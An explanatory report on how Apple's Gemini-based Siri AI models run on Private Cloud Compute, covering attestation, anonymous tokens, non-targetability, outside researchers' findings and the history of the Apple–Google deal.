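# Gemini-based models for Siri on Apple's Private Cloud Compute

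## What the arrangement is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. On 14 September 2026 Apple released a rebuilt version, Siri AI, which runs on AI models that Apple developed with Google. Apple controls the software that takes in a request, runs a model on it and returns the answer. Two of the five models run on the user's own device, two run on servers with Apple's chips, and the most capable runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. All three server models run inside Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system that Apple designed so that its servers keep no user data and nobody, including Apple, can read it. Apple therefore promises users that Google cannot see their requests, even those handled in Google's data centres.

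### Two rivals and their products

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features it has added to its operating systems since 2024. These include tools that rewrite text, summarise notifications and edit photos, and now Siri as well. The features run on the Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Apple built the third generation of these models, AFM 3, with Google.

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Gemini is also the name of Google's assistant on Android phones, the counterpart to Siri on the iPhone. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, attributes some of the public confusion to this shared name and notes that the two assistants are separate products. According to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Federighi, Apple's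 software chief, told reporters in June 2026, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none."

Google competes with Apple by making Android, the main alternative to the iPhone's operating system, and by selling its own phones. Welch (2026) reported in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that Apple hoped some of its new features would match or overtake what Gemini could do on the latest Samsung and Google phones. Apple still chose its rival as a supplier. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the companies said Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for Apple's own models.

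The rivalry matters for privacy because Siri AI handles unusually personal material. Apple (2026) gives the examples of a hotel confirmation number in an old email, a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, and photos from a family trip. Sullivan (2026) observes in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that such tasks require access to mail, photos, messages and calendars, which Apple has spent years walling off. Apple also markets Siri as "the world's most private digital assistant". If Google received the material in readable form, Apple would be handing its customers' correspondence to a competitor for those customers.

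### What happens when a phone sends a request

At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri to plan a watch party for a World Cup match. Sullivan writes that Siri fetched the tournament schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation that included the recipe.

On-device software that Apple calls the System Orchestrator coordinates such a job. It can draw on an index of the user's personal content, whatever is on the screen, and a list of actions that apps make available. For some requests, a model on the phone does the rest. For harder ones, Federighi explained, the orchestrator contacts a larger model on a server. The phone then sends the user's question and the personal material the model needs to answer it, which in the watch-party case would presumably include the message about the cookies.

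With an ordinary cloud service, the phone encrypts the request using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, so that anyone who intercepts the request can't read it. But TLS protects the request only until it reaches the service. There, a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among many servers, often decrypts the request and passes it on. The server that runs the model then works on readable text.

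A language model has to compute on the text it receives, so the text cannot ordinarily stay encrypted on the server. The model turns words into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by numbers of its own, and encrypted input would normally produce meaningless output. iMessage can use encryption that only the users' own devices can undo because Apple's servers only have to deliver the messages. A technique called homomorphic encryption does allow computation on data that stays encrypted. However, the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that it did not yet scale to large language models, and that Apple therefore needed access to unencrypted data.

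So the request is readable on some machine at some point. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that introduced the system, lists ways this can expose users' data. A software update may add logging that accidentally records users' questions. Someone troubleshooting the load balancer may log thousands of requests. Administrators have remote access to live servers for emergencies, and one rushing to back up data during an outage may copy personal data too. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access.

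Most of these failures can happen without bad faith, and users would have no way to notice them, because outsiders generally cannot check what software a cloud service is running. Apple wrote the list to argue for its own alternative, but it fairly describes the ordinary cloud, where users have to trust a company's statement that it keeps no logs. With PCC, the phone encrypts each request to keys that belong to particular servers it has already checked, so the load balancer cannot decrypt the request.

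### Terms for the models

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called **weights**. Training sets them, and the model answers a question by doing arithmetic with them. When people count weights, they usually call them **parameters**. AFM 3 Core, the smaller of the two models that run on Apple's devices, has 3 billion parameters, according to Apple. At two bytes each, they would take up 6 gigabytes, a large share of a phone's memory, so Apple compresses them. The Gemini model that Apple reportedly licensed has about 1.2 trillion parameters, or 2.4 terabytes at the same size. No phone could hold that in memory, so the model has to run on servers.

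A model's weights are a file that people can copy. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without its maker's involvement, even on a computer with no internet connection.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Engineers give the large model a task, such as shortening an email, and record its answer. They adjust the small model's weights until its answer is close to the recorded one, and repeat this over many tasks. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, described the four AFM 3 models that run on Apple's chips as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). A distilled model has its own weights and does not need the larger model once training is over.

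### Terms for the servers

Even if a company publishes its server software and experts find nothing in it that stores or leaks requests, a phone still has to check that the server it contacts runs that software and not an altered version. The usual method is **attestation**, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of which software the server is running. The statement contains a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. If an engineer adds a line that saves every question to disk, the new fingerprint won't match any on the published list of fingerprints, and the phone won't send any data. PCC requires a check of this kind for every request.

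Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe. A harmful program that Apple had approved and listed would pass the check, so someone also has to read the code.

A signature can be trusted only if the key that made it stays secret, because an attacker who extracts the key from one server can sign a false statement on another. The chip or key that all the checks ultimately depend on is the **root of trust**. In Apple's own servers, the keys come from the Secure Enclave, a security processor that Apple also puts in the iPhone. In Google's data centres, Apple has to rely on other companies' chips. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2026 post on the move to Google Cloud, Apple uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors there for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, so breaking one vendor's chip should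 not be enough to defeat the checks.

The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In an ordinary cloud service, the load balancer decrypts requests, so it is part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in it can expose what users wrote. In PCC, the load balancer has no decryption key and is outside the trusted computing base, so a bug in it might delay or lose requests but would not reveal their text. A smaller trusted computing base is better because there is less to check. The one for the servers at Google is large, since Apple includes everything from the firmware and operating systems up to the application code.

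**Confidential computing** is meant to stop the owner of a data centre from reading its customers' data while that data is being processed. A company that rents space in someone else's data centre usually gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The owner's software runs underneath and can ordinarily read the virtual machine's memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the owner's software cannot obtain. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM. If a Google administrator copied the memory of such a machine while it was answering a Siri request, the copy should be unreadable.

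Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone against attackers who have privileged access outside the confidential VM. It mentions side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. NVIDIA, whose chips provide part of the protection, makes a stronger claim about the same technology, writing that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Apple's caution is the better guide. Unlike with homomorphic encryption, the data is still unencrypted inside the processor, and the user ends up trusting the chip's maker instead of the owner of the servers.

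### Three ways to depend on another company's AI

The sentence "Siri runs on Gemini" could describe at least three arrangements, and they have different consequences for a user's data.

A company can train its own model with another company's technology, by distillation or by renting that company's computers. Apple did both, and it ran the first and largest stage of training on cloud TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. With either method, the supplier's part ends before anyone uses the model, so user data need not reach the supplier, provided that none of it was in the training material. Apple states that it does not train on users' private personal data or their interactions. That assurance is weaker than attestation, because a phone cannot check what data a model was trained on.

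Or a company may run the other's finished weights on its own servers. This is a closer commercial tie. Sullivan relays a *Bloomberg* report that Google had licensed a specialised version of Gemini to Apple for about $1 billion a year. The closer tie changes little for privacy, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a connection to Google. Only the software around the model can do that, and whoever runs the servers controls that software, so user data need not reach the model's maker here either. The weights do carry over the maker's mistakes, including any flaws in the model's behaviour that nobody noticed in training. If the model can use tools, such as one that fetches web pages, those flaws could lead it to send data somewhere it should not, so the surrounding software has to limit what the tools can do.

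Using the other company's servers is different, because the data must physically go there. Normally the supplier also runs the software and can read what comes in, as happens when Siri, with the user's permission, passes a question to ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers. A supplier can instead provide only the building and the machines, while the customer decides what runs on them and the hardware keeps the memory sealed. The data still reaches the supplier's premises, but whether the supplier can read it depends on attestation, the roots of trust and the rest of the trusted computing base.

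Under Apple's arrangement with Google, the four models that run on Apple's own hardware depend on Google for their training, but a request to one of them doesn't need to reach a Google machine. The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, depends on Google for both training and servers. According to Welch, Sebastien Marineau-Mes, a senior executive on Apple's AI team, told reporters that "Apple devices are only allowed to talk to software that's been signed by Apple". Apple says this rule applies wherever the servers are.

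It is harder to tell whether any of the five contains weights that began as Google's. Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, which would not rule out a version Google made only for Apple. The joint statement of January 2026 was vaguer. It said the new models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", which could describe any of the three kinds of dependence. For a user who wants to know who can read a request, the origin of the weights matters much less than where the server is and who controls its software. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the difficult case on both counts. Sullivan wrote in June 2026 that, until Apple opened the Google part of the system to outside inspection, its security rested largely on Apple's word.

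## 2024: how Private Cloud Compute protects a request on Apple's own servers

Apple announced PCC in June 2024, together with Apple Intelligence. Apple ran its own models on servers with its own chips, and Google had no part in it. Two of today's three server models still run on this form of PCC. When Apple moved the most capable one to Google's data centres in 2026, it wrote that the core requirements "remain exactly the same".

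Because a server has to read the request, Apple set out to control that server as tightly as it controls an iPhone. It also tried to ensure that breaking into one server would barely help an attacker target a particular person.

### The five requirements

Apple built the system around five requirements, each an answer to a way in which an ordinary cloud service can fail.

| Requirement | What could otherwise happen | Main mechanism in PCC |
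|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A request survives in a log, a backup or leftover memory | The node deletes the data after replying, and every restart destroys the key to its disk |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on a staff promise or on equipment that nobody can analyse | The phone encrypts to the node's own keys, and the node runs only signed code |
| No privileged runtime access | An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, looks inside a live server | The node has no remote shell and no debugging tools, and only approved log fields can leave it |
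| Non-targetability | An attacker who controls a few servers steers one person's requests to them | Anonymous credentials, a third-party relay and a limited set of nodes for each request |
| Verifiable transparency | The company publishes one program and runs another | A public log of approved software, which the phone checks before it sends anything |

The first requirement is stricter than the usual promise to keep no logs. User data must not be available to Apple's staff, "not even during active processing", so engineers must be unable to view incoming requests, even if the server deletes them a second later.

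Apple calls a guarantee "enforceable" if it is possible to constrain and analyse every component the guarantee depends on. The load balancer of an ordinary cloud service fails this test. Apple was aiming for a service with technical limits on what it can do, which Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, contrasts with one that makes a promise about data.

The fifth requirement exists because a guarantee could be enforceable without anyone outside Apple being able to tell. Apple must let researchers examine the software and confirm that the production servers run the same software they examined.

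Non-targetability, one of the five requirements, means that an intruder on a PCC node must have no way to choose whose requests reach that node. The intruder should find only the requests that arrive during the break-in. In a typical cloud application, by contrast, every server holds the password to the whole user database, so an intruder on one server can look up anybody, including people who haven't used the service for months.

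### The server and how it starts

*Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a PCC node as essentially a Mac that runs a customised iOS. The node only answers requests with Apple's models, and Rich Mogull (2024), in *On TidBITS*, pointed out that this gave Apple more freedom in designing the controls than a general cloud provider has. Apple could remove whatever its models didn't need, while a company that rents out servers must let its customers run almost anything.

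At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components, takes high-resolution images of them, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them. Apple (2026) later published an audit report on this process. After these checks, Apple issues a certificate for the keys in the server's Secure Enclave. A phone will not send data to a server whose certificate it can't validate.

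The Secure Enclave protects the private keys that decrypt users' requests, and Apple says nobody can copy or extract them. It also generates a new random encryption key for the node's data disk at every restart and never stores the old one. If a bug caused the node to write somebody's email to that disk, the next restart would make the email unreadable. Until then, the only protection would be the deletion of data after each request.

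When a node starts, Secure Boot, which Apple also uses on the iPhone, lets only authorised software run. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of PCC by the security company Sentry, describes the next steps. A program called `darwin-init` runs first, with full administrator rights, and fetches the node's configuration. It then downloads the operating system and services as signed bundles, called cryptexes, and installs them one at a time. Finally, it restarts everything above the core of the operating system, and the normal services start. If any bundle fails to install, the check fails and the node hangs with no services running. The early stage is delicate because `darwin-init` writes to the disk before the services that enforce the node's normal rules are running. Sentry's researcher found the bug CVE-2026-20685 in this stage.

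Once a node has started, it can run only the programs on a list called the trust cache. Apple signs the list and approves it for that specific node, the Secure Enclave loads it, and nobody can add to it while the node runs. This also rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code while it runs. Trail of Bits noted that machine-learning software commonly uses this technique to speed up slow Python code, and that it has long been a source of security holes. The firm had published an attack that swaps a model's weights while the model is loading. Apple wrote its server software in Swift, a language compiled to machine code before the program runs, which in the firm's view should prevent such attacks. The firm was less sure of the code for the graphics processor, because Metal, Apple's tool for writing it, lacks Swift's protections against memory errors.

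Administrators usually repair a failing server through a remote shell, which lets them run any command from a distance. Anyone with shell access could also search for users' data, so Apple left the remote shell out of PCC, along with the tools for debugging a running program. A skilled intruder with a shell could have misused the programs already on the node, even though the signed list would have stopped them from loading new ones.

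Apple's staff still need to know whether the servers are working. PCC has no general-purpose logging, which would let a programmer record any line of text. Only fields that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave the node, and a separate program filters them on the way out. For example, a field for the number of seconds a request took can't hold a sentence from an email. Before Apple had published the fields, Trail of Bits observed that how much this protects users depends on what the fields are. The firm also noted that with so little information coming out, Apple's engineers might not notice if people began asking for things the model had never been trained to handle.

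### One request, from the phone to the reply

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) is the best outside account of what happens when the model on a phone can't handle a Siri request, such as a question about a long email thread. The researchers reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and a research iPhone, using text summaries in the Notes app as their test, and confirmed that both devices use the protocol Apple had published.

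A background program on the device decides whether the request needs a server and does not tell the user. Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. In their tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summarising an email or turning text into a list went to PCC.

Apple pays for the servers, so it wants to admit only genuine Apple devices and limit how much each one uses. It does this with anonymous credentials, because making users log in would attach a name to every question. The credentials use blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

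In the RSA version that Apple uses, simplified here, the signing service has two public numbers, *n* and *e*, and a secret number *d*. They are related so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The device picks a random token *m* and a random blinding number *r*, and the exchange runs as follows:

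1. The device sends *m* × *r*<sup>e</sup>, which hides *m*.
2. The service raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *m*<sup>d</sup> × *r*.
3. The device divides by *r* and is left with *m*<sup>d</sup>, a valid signature on a token that the service has never seen.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 show the steps. A device with token 5 and blinding number 2 would compute 5 × 2³ = 40 and send 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The service would compute 7⁷ and return its remainder, 28, which the device would halve to get the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. When the pair 5 and 14 is presented later, the service cannot connect it to that exchange, because it received only 7 and returned only 28, and some blinding number would link 7 to any other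 token just as well.

Apple does this twice. The device first proves to an identity service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived token. It then presents this token to a second service, through the relay described below, and gets a batch of one-time tokens, one for each request. Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac's target supply is about 50 one-time tokens, which expire after roughly 12 hours, and that the long-lived token lasts at least several days. They suspect that Apple added the second stage because a token used for days would itself become an identifier.

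The device requests servers from PCC's load balancer, which returns the few nodes in the fleet that are most likely to be ready. The device checks that Apple has certified each node's keys and that the fingerprints in the node's attestation match a release in the transparency log.

The log stops Apple, or someone inside Apple, from secretly running a special version of the software. Without it, an engineer with access to the signing system could approve software that saves requests, run it on a few nodes for an afternoon and remove it. Phones won't send requests to those nodes until the special version is in the public log, and Apple promised that nobody can remove an entry without detection. Logs of this kind generally compute one short fingerprint from all the entries, so anyone who kept yesterday's fingerprint can check whether the older entries have changed.

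The log holds only fingerprints of the software, however. Apple committed to publishing the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if it released the relevant updates earlier. A bad version could therefore answer requests for up to three months before outsiders could read it, though the evidence would then be permanent.

The device encrypts the request with a key made for that request. It encrypts that key separately for each node that passed the check, so any one of those nodes, but no other machine, can decrypt the request. The long-lived token goes inside the encrypted part, and a one-time token goes outside it.

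The package travels through a relay run by another company. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among the operators. The operator can see the phone's network address but cannot read the package, and Apple receives the package without the address. Neither company alone can link the two, but they could if they shared what they know.

**Processing, reply and deletion.** A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the package to a node, which decrypts it, runs the model and returns the answer. Larger jobs can involve several nodes. The contents list of Apple's *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, as captured by the tracking site ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on this case, in which one node checks another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. The software deletes the request after the answer is sent. It also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled user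 data, in case a bug left something behind.

The real system differs from the published description in some details. Dittmar and colleagues could use the same one-time token between two and five times before it stopped working. The service also answered when they swapped in tokens from another Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two tokens belong together. The node still accepted the long-lived token after they overwrote its signature with zeros. That fits Zhou and colleagues' findings in Apple's source code, where a setting that is off by default decides whether a failed check of this token stops the request.

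Most of these lapses weaken Apple's control over who uses its servers without exposing anyone's email. One detail does affect privacy, because each one-time token carries an extra value that ties it to the long-lived token, and the node receives everything needed to make the connection. A compromised node could therefore tell that several requests it handled came from the same device, though not whose device it was. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

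### What an attacker gains from a few compromised nodes

Apple assumed that an attacker might one day break into a PCC node, perhaps with physical access and enough expertise to defeat some of the chip's protections. Each request is encrypted to only a few nodes, so such an attacker would get a small share of the traffic.

The share is easy to work out with assumed numbers. Apple has not published the size of its fleet in these terms, so take 10,000 nodes, 10 of them compromised, and a phone that encrypts each request to 20 nodes picked at random. The chance that the first node picked is sound is 9,990 in 10,000. For the second it is 9,989 in 9,999, and so on through all 20. Multiplied together, these give a 98 percent chance that every node is sound:

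1 − (9,990/10,000 × 9,989/9,999 × … × 9,971/9,981) ≈ 0.02

So there is about a 2 percent chance that a compromised node could decrypt a given request. If the load balancer picks one of the 20 nodes at random, the chance that it sends the request to a compromised one is only 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The attacker reaches 2 percent only by also capturing packages meant for other nodes.

The attacker would need about 340 compromised nodes, instead of 10, to have a 50% chance of being able to decrypt one particular request. Apple expects to notice an attack broad enough to break into that many sealed and inspected servers.

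The risk grows with repeated use. Someone who sends 50 requests, each to a fresh random set of nodes, has about a 63 percent chance that the 10 bad nodes could decrypt at least one of them. Non-targetability means that an attacker can't choose whose requests reach those nodes, but some users may still be exposed.

To steer a particular journalist's requests, an attacker must recognise them before they reach a node. At that point, the load balancer receives only the name of the model the request needs, some other routing details, and a token that cannot be traced to a person. The network address is the relay's, so an attacker who controlled the load balancer would have to break into the relay as well.

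The attacker could send everybody to the 10 bad nodes instead of choosing targets. With the assumed numbers, each node should appear in 20 out of every 10,000 lists that phones receive. If the same 10 appeared in every list, anyone who collected the lists would notice, and Apple says that outsiders can audit the selection statistically for this reason. But Trail of Bits argued that an attacker with that much control should also be able to fake the statistics, unless the auditors take their measurements from the network itself.

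The text of a request is harder to anonymize than its metadata. Trail of Bits also pointed out that there is virtually no way to filter every personal detail out of what users send to a language model. An email that begins with the journalist's name identifies her to whoever reads it. The attacker still can't route her email to a compromised node, but would recognize it if it arrived at one.

Apple's load balancer also picks nodes that are likely to be free, so its choice is not quite random. The 2 percent therefore illustrates the principle but does not measure the real system.

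### What Apple gave to researchers

In October 2024 Apple opened PCC to public inspection, having earlier given access to some auditors and selected researchers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes what it made available to everyone else, including the Security Guide, which explains the design and how it should withstand various attacks.

The most useful item was probably the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that runs the PCC node software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. A researcher can use it to check that the transparency log is consistent, download the software for any release in the log, and start that release in a virtual machine. They can then send questions to a demonstration model, watch how the software handles them, and change the software to see what breaks. The environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave,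 which nobody outside Apple had been able to study in this way before. Sentry's researcher found CVE-2026-20685 with these tools.

Testing the software at home has limits. Apple had to adapt the startup process and the core of the operating system to run in a virtual machine, and testing a virtual Secure Enclave can't reveal flaws in the physical one. Testers can learn how a release behaves, but they have to rely on attestation as evidence that Apple's servers run it.

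Apple also released the source code of some important parts, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces those checks, and the filter for outgoing logs. It published unencrypted versions of the Secure Enclave firmware and the program that starts the node, which it had not done for any earlier platform. But the released source code was not open source. In *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a blog post that collected early reactions, the developer Saagar Jha noted that Apple's licence allowed use of the code for only 90 days.

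For everything else, researchers have the finished programs in machine code. Dittmar and colleagues criticise PCC's lack of reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same file that Apple runs, proving that the file was built from that code. The finished programs also lack function names, so reading them is slow. In practice, researchers look for differences between the source code and a program's behaviour, which is how the discrepancies in the token checks came to light.

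Apple added rewards for anyone who found a serious flaw:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any permissions, through a remote attack on request data | $1,000,000 |
| Getting at a user's request data outside the protected nodes, through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Getting at such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
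| Accidental disclosure of data through a faulty setup | $50,000 |

These sums are comparable to what Apple pays for flaws in the iPhone's operating system. They give a skilled attacker a legal way to earn money from finding a flaw, though a government that wanted the data might well offer more.

Dittmar and colleagues also tested the service from the outside by building a chat program that sent PCC thousands of test questions without any earlier conversation attached. The answers never depended on earlier exchanges. This agrees with Apple's claim that the nodes keep nothing, but it is weak support, because a server that saved every question and never used it would have given the same answers.

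### What users still had to take on trust

Outside experts mostly liked the design. Trail of Bits called it exceptional and thought it went beyond most other cloud AI services. Their main reservation was about who vouches for the hardware.

A phone relies on a certificate from Apple to verify that a key sits inside a genuine Secure Enclave. In the same collection of reactions, a commenter writing as mike_hearn said Apple was doing everything right "except that the root of trust for everything is Apple itself". If Apple certified a key that it had generated somewhere else, he explained, an ordinary computer with that key could pass as a PCC node running approved software while it ran something entirely different. Researchers could not detect this by studying the published programs, because the false node would not be running them.

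He compared this with conventional confidential computing, where one company makes the processor and another operates the server. The operator would like to bypass the protection but doesn't have the signing keys, while the chip maker has the keys but no data to steal. PCC runs on Apple silicon, so Apple is both chip maker and operator. Apple involves many employees and an outside observer in certifying the servers, but he thought this helps only if some of them would speak out against a powerful order, or if the observer would be willing and able to shut the service down. Trail of Bits similarly concluded that attestation gives users limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys.

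The objection is correct, but it applies to Apple acting as a company, whether by choice or because a government compels it. PCC's protections against a careless engineer, a dishonest administrator or a criminal with a stolen password do not depend on Apple's good faith in this way. If Apple wanted to read someone's messages, it would also have an easier route than forging a server, because it writes the phone's software, which handles the messages before they are encrypted. iPhone owners were already trusting Apple not to do that. With PCC, they also had to trust hardware that neither they nor independent researchers could physically inspect.

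They also had to trust the chips. Trail of Bits had recently published LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several makers' graphics processors that let one program read the output of a language model run by another program on the same machine. It affected Apple's M2 chips, some of which were still vulnerable in June 2024, but not NVIDIA's chips. The firm expected more such flaws in Apple's hardware, which had been used and tested less in AI data centres. It added that non-targetability would help, since an attacker could not easily get onto the same machine as a chosen victim.

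Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a long thread about PCC when Apple announced it. Digital Trends' *Apple hasn’t answered the most important question about its AI features* (2024) discussed the thread the next day. Trail of Bits reported that one of his doubts was how much of the software Apple would release for inspection. The October release partly answered this. Two years later, in Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri*, Green wrote that private inference, the general term for systems like PCC, "probably does what it says" in protecting data from the company that runs the model. By then he was more worried about what an AI assistant might send to others while carrying out tasks.

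## 2025 to January 2026: from Apple's own models to the agreement with Google

When Apple announced PCC in June 2024, it also promised a more personal Siri that would understand what was on the screen, act inside apps and answer questions using the user's messages and mail. PCC went into service that year without the new Siri. Over the next year and a half, Apple gave up trying to build the new Siri with its own models alone and agreed to base it on Google's.

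Apple and Google announced very little about how they reached their agreement. Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and The Information, whose sources were nearly always anonymous.

### The delay and the search for a supplier

Apple admitted the delay on 7 March 2025. According to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025), the company needed longer than it had thought and now expected to release the features "in the coming year". A week later, Willison's *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (2025) excerpted a Bloomberg story about an internal meeting where Robby Walker, who ran Siri, told his staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for an assistant that sends messages on its owner's behalf.

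Part of the trouble was that Apple had tried to join the old Siri, which handled fixed commands such as setting a timer, to a second system based on large language models. Federighi told employees in August 2025 that this hybrid architecture would never have reached "Apple quality", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple to fine-tune Gemini independently, no Google branding on Siri, more* (2026).

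In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple was also considering models from other companies and was talking to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to 9to5Mac's account of the report, *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025), Apple had asked both companies to train versions of their models that could run on PCC, on servers with Apple's chips. Bloomberg's story in The Japan Times said these versions were for testing.

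When Siri passed a question to ChatGPT, the question went to OpenAI's servers. Apple now asked for a copy of a model that it could run itself, and this request mattered more for privacy than the choice of company.

Apple kept working on its own models. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple was developing two versions of the assistant in parallel, Linwood using its own models and Glenwood using another company's. Google became involved in August. Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) described the discussions as early, but Google had already started training a model that could run on Apple's servers.

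Anthropic had long been the favourite. Apple had found in tests that Anthropic's technology suited Siri better than its own, and Gruber (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's model also beat Gemini in Apple's internal comparison. However, Google "made more sense financially", partly because it and Apple already did business over search.

Reports differ on the price of the Anthropic alternative. According to the June report, Anthropic wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that rose sharply each year. In November the figure was $1.5 billion a year, according to a CNET story excerpted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) recounts a January 2026 podcast in which Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter behind most of these stories, said Anthropic had wanted "several billion dollars a year" at a price that doubled annually. These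 accounts could be compatible, since a fee that began at $1.5 billion and doubled each year would reach $6 billion in the third year and average $3.5 billion over the three. But those terms are a guess, and it is safest to treat $1.5 billion as a rough lower figure.

A person close to OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company had taken "a conscious decision" in autumn 2025 not to become Apple's custom model provider, preferring to work on its own device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* points out that this wording leaves open whether Apple ever made an offer.

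### The reported plan of November 2025

Most of the figures people quote about the deal come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), published on 5 November. Its unnamed sources said Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The companies were then still finalising the agreement, and they confirmed neither figure when they announced it in January.

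The model would be eight times the size of the one Apple was then running in the cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model* gives the other sizes, including that of a large model Apple was reportedly building itself. The memory figures again assume two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's model on the device | 3 billion | 6 gigabytes |
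| Apple's cloud model in 2025 | 150 billion | 300 gigabytes |
| Apple's own planned cloud model | 1 trillion | 2 terabytes |
| Custom Gemini model | 1.2 trillion | 2.4 terabytes |

MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* argued that the custom Gemini would probably be a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters, has 384 experts and picks 8 for each token, so it uses only about 32 billion parameters at a time. At the same proportion, the custom Gemini would use about 38 billion. This design greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the servers must therefore have room for the whole model.

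According to Bloomberg, Gemini would handle Siri's "summarizer and planner functions", and Apple's own models would still run some of the other features. MacStories said it didn't know what the planner was. Presumably it's the part that breaks a request into steps. In the watch-party example, the planner would have Siri look up the match schedule, search the user's messages for the cookies and then draft the invitation, while the summariser would condense the results. If so, Google's model would handle the tasks that involve reading the most personal material.

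The Gemini-based model would run on "Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers", in Bloomberg's words, and Apple had already set aside hardware for it. Bloomberg inferred that using Apple's servers would keep user data separate from Google's infrastructure.

Apple apparently regarded the arrangement as temporary. The head of its models team and other members had left for competitors, but management still hoped to replace Gemini and wanted Apple's own trillion-parameter model ready for consumer use as early as 2026.

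Apple and Google both discussed the partnership in public about two months after Bloomberg's Gurman wrote that he expected neither company ever would.

### How the plan would have kept requests from Google

Under the reported plan, Google's engineers would train the custom model and give Apple the weights. Apple would copy them to its PCC nodes, and requests would reach those nodes as before.

After delivering the weights, Google would have no part in answering users' questions. It would not receive the questions or have any way of knowing that anyone had asked one.

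If Apple had instead paid to use a model that Google ran as a service, Google would have received the requests, though Apple could have asked it to promise to delete them.

Some information could still have reached Google indirectly. MacStories supposed that the new Siri would use Google's search engine, in which case Google would receive the search terms regardless of who ran the model. Those terms might reveal something about the user even if the emails behind them stayed on the PCC node. According to The Information, Apple could also ask Google to change how the model behaved. Apple might want to show Google examples of bad answers, but these would have to come from testers or Apple's engineers because PCC does not keep users' requests.

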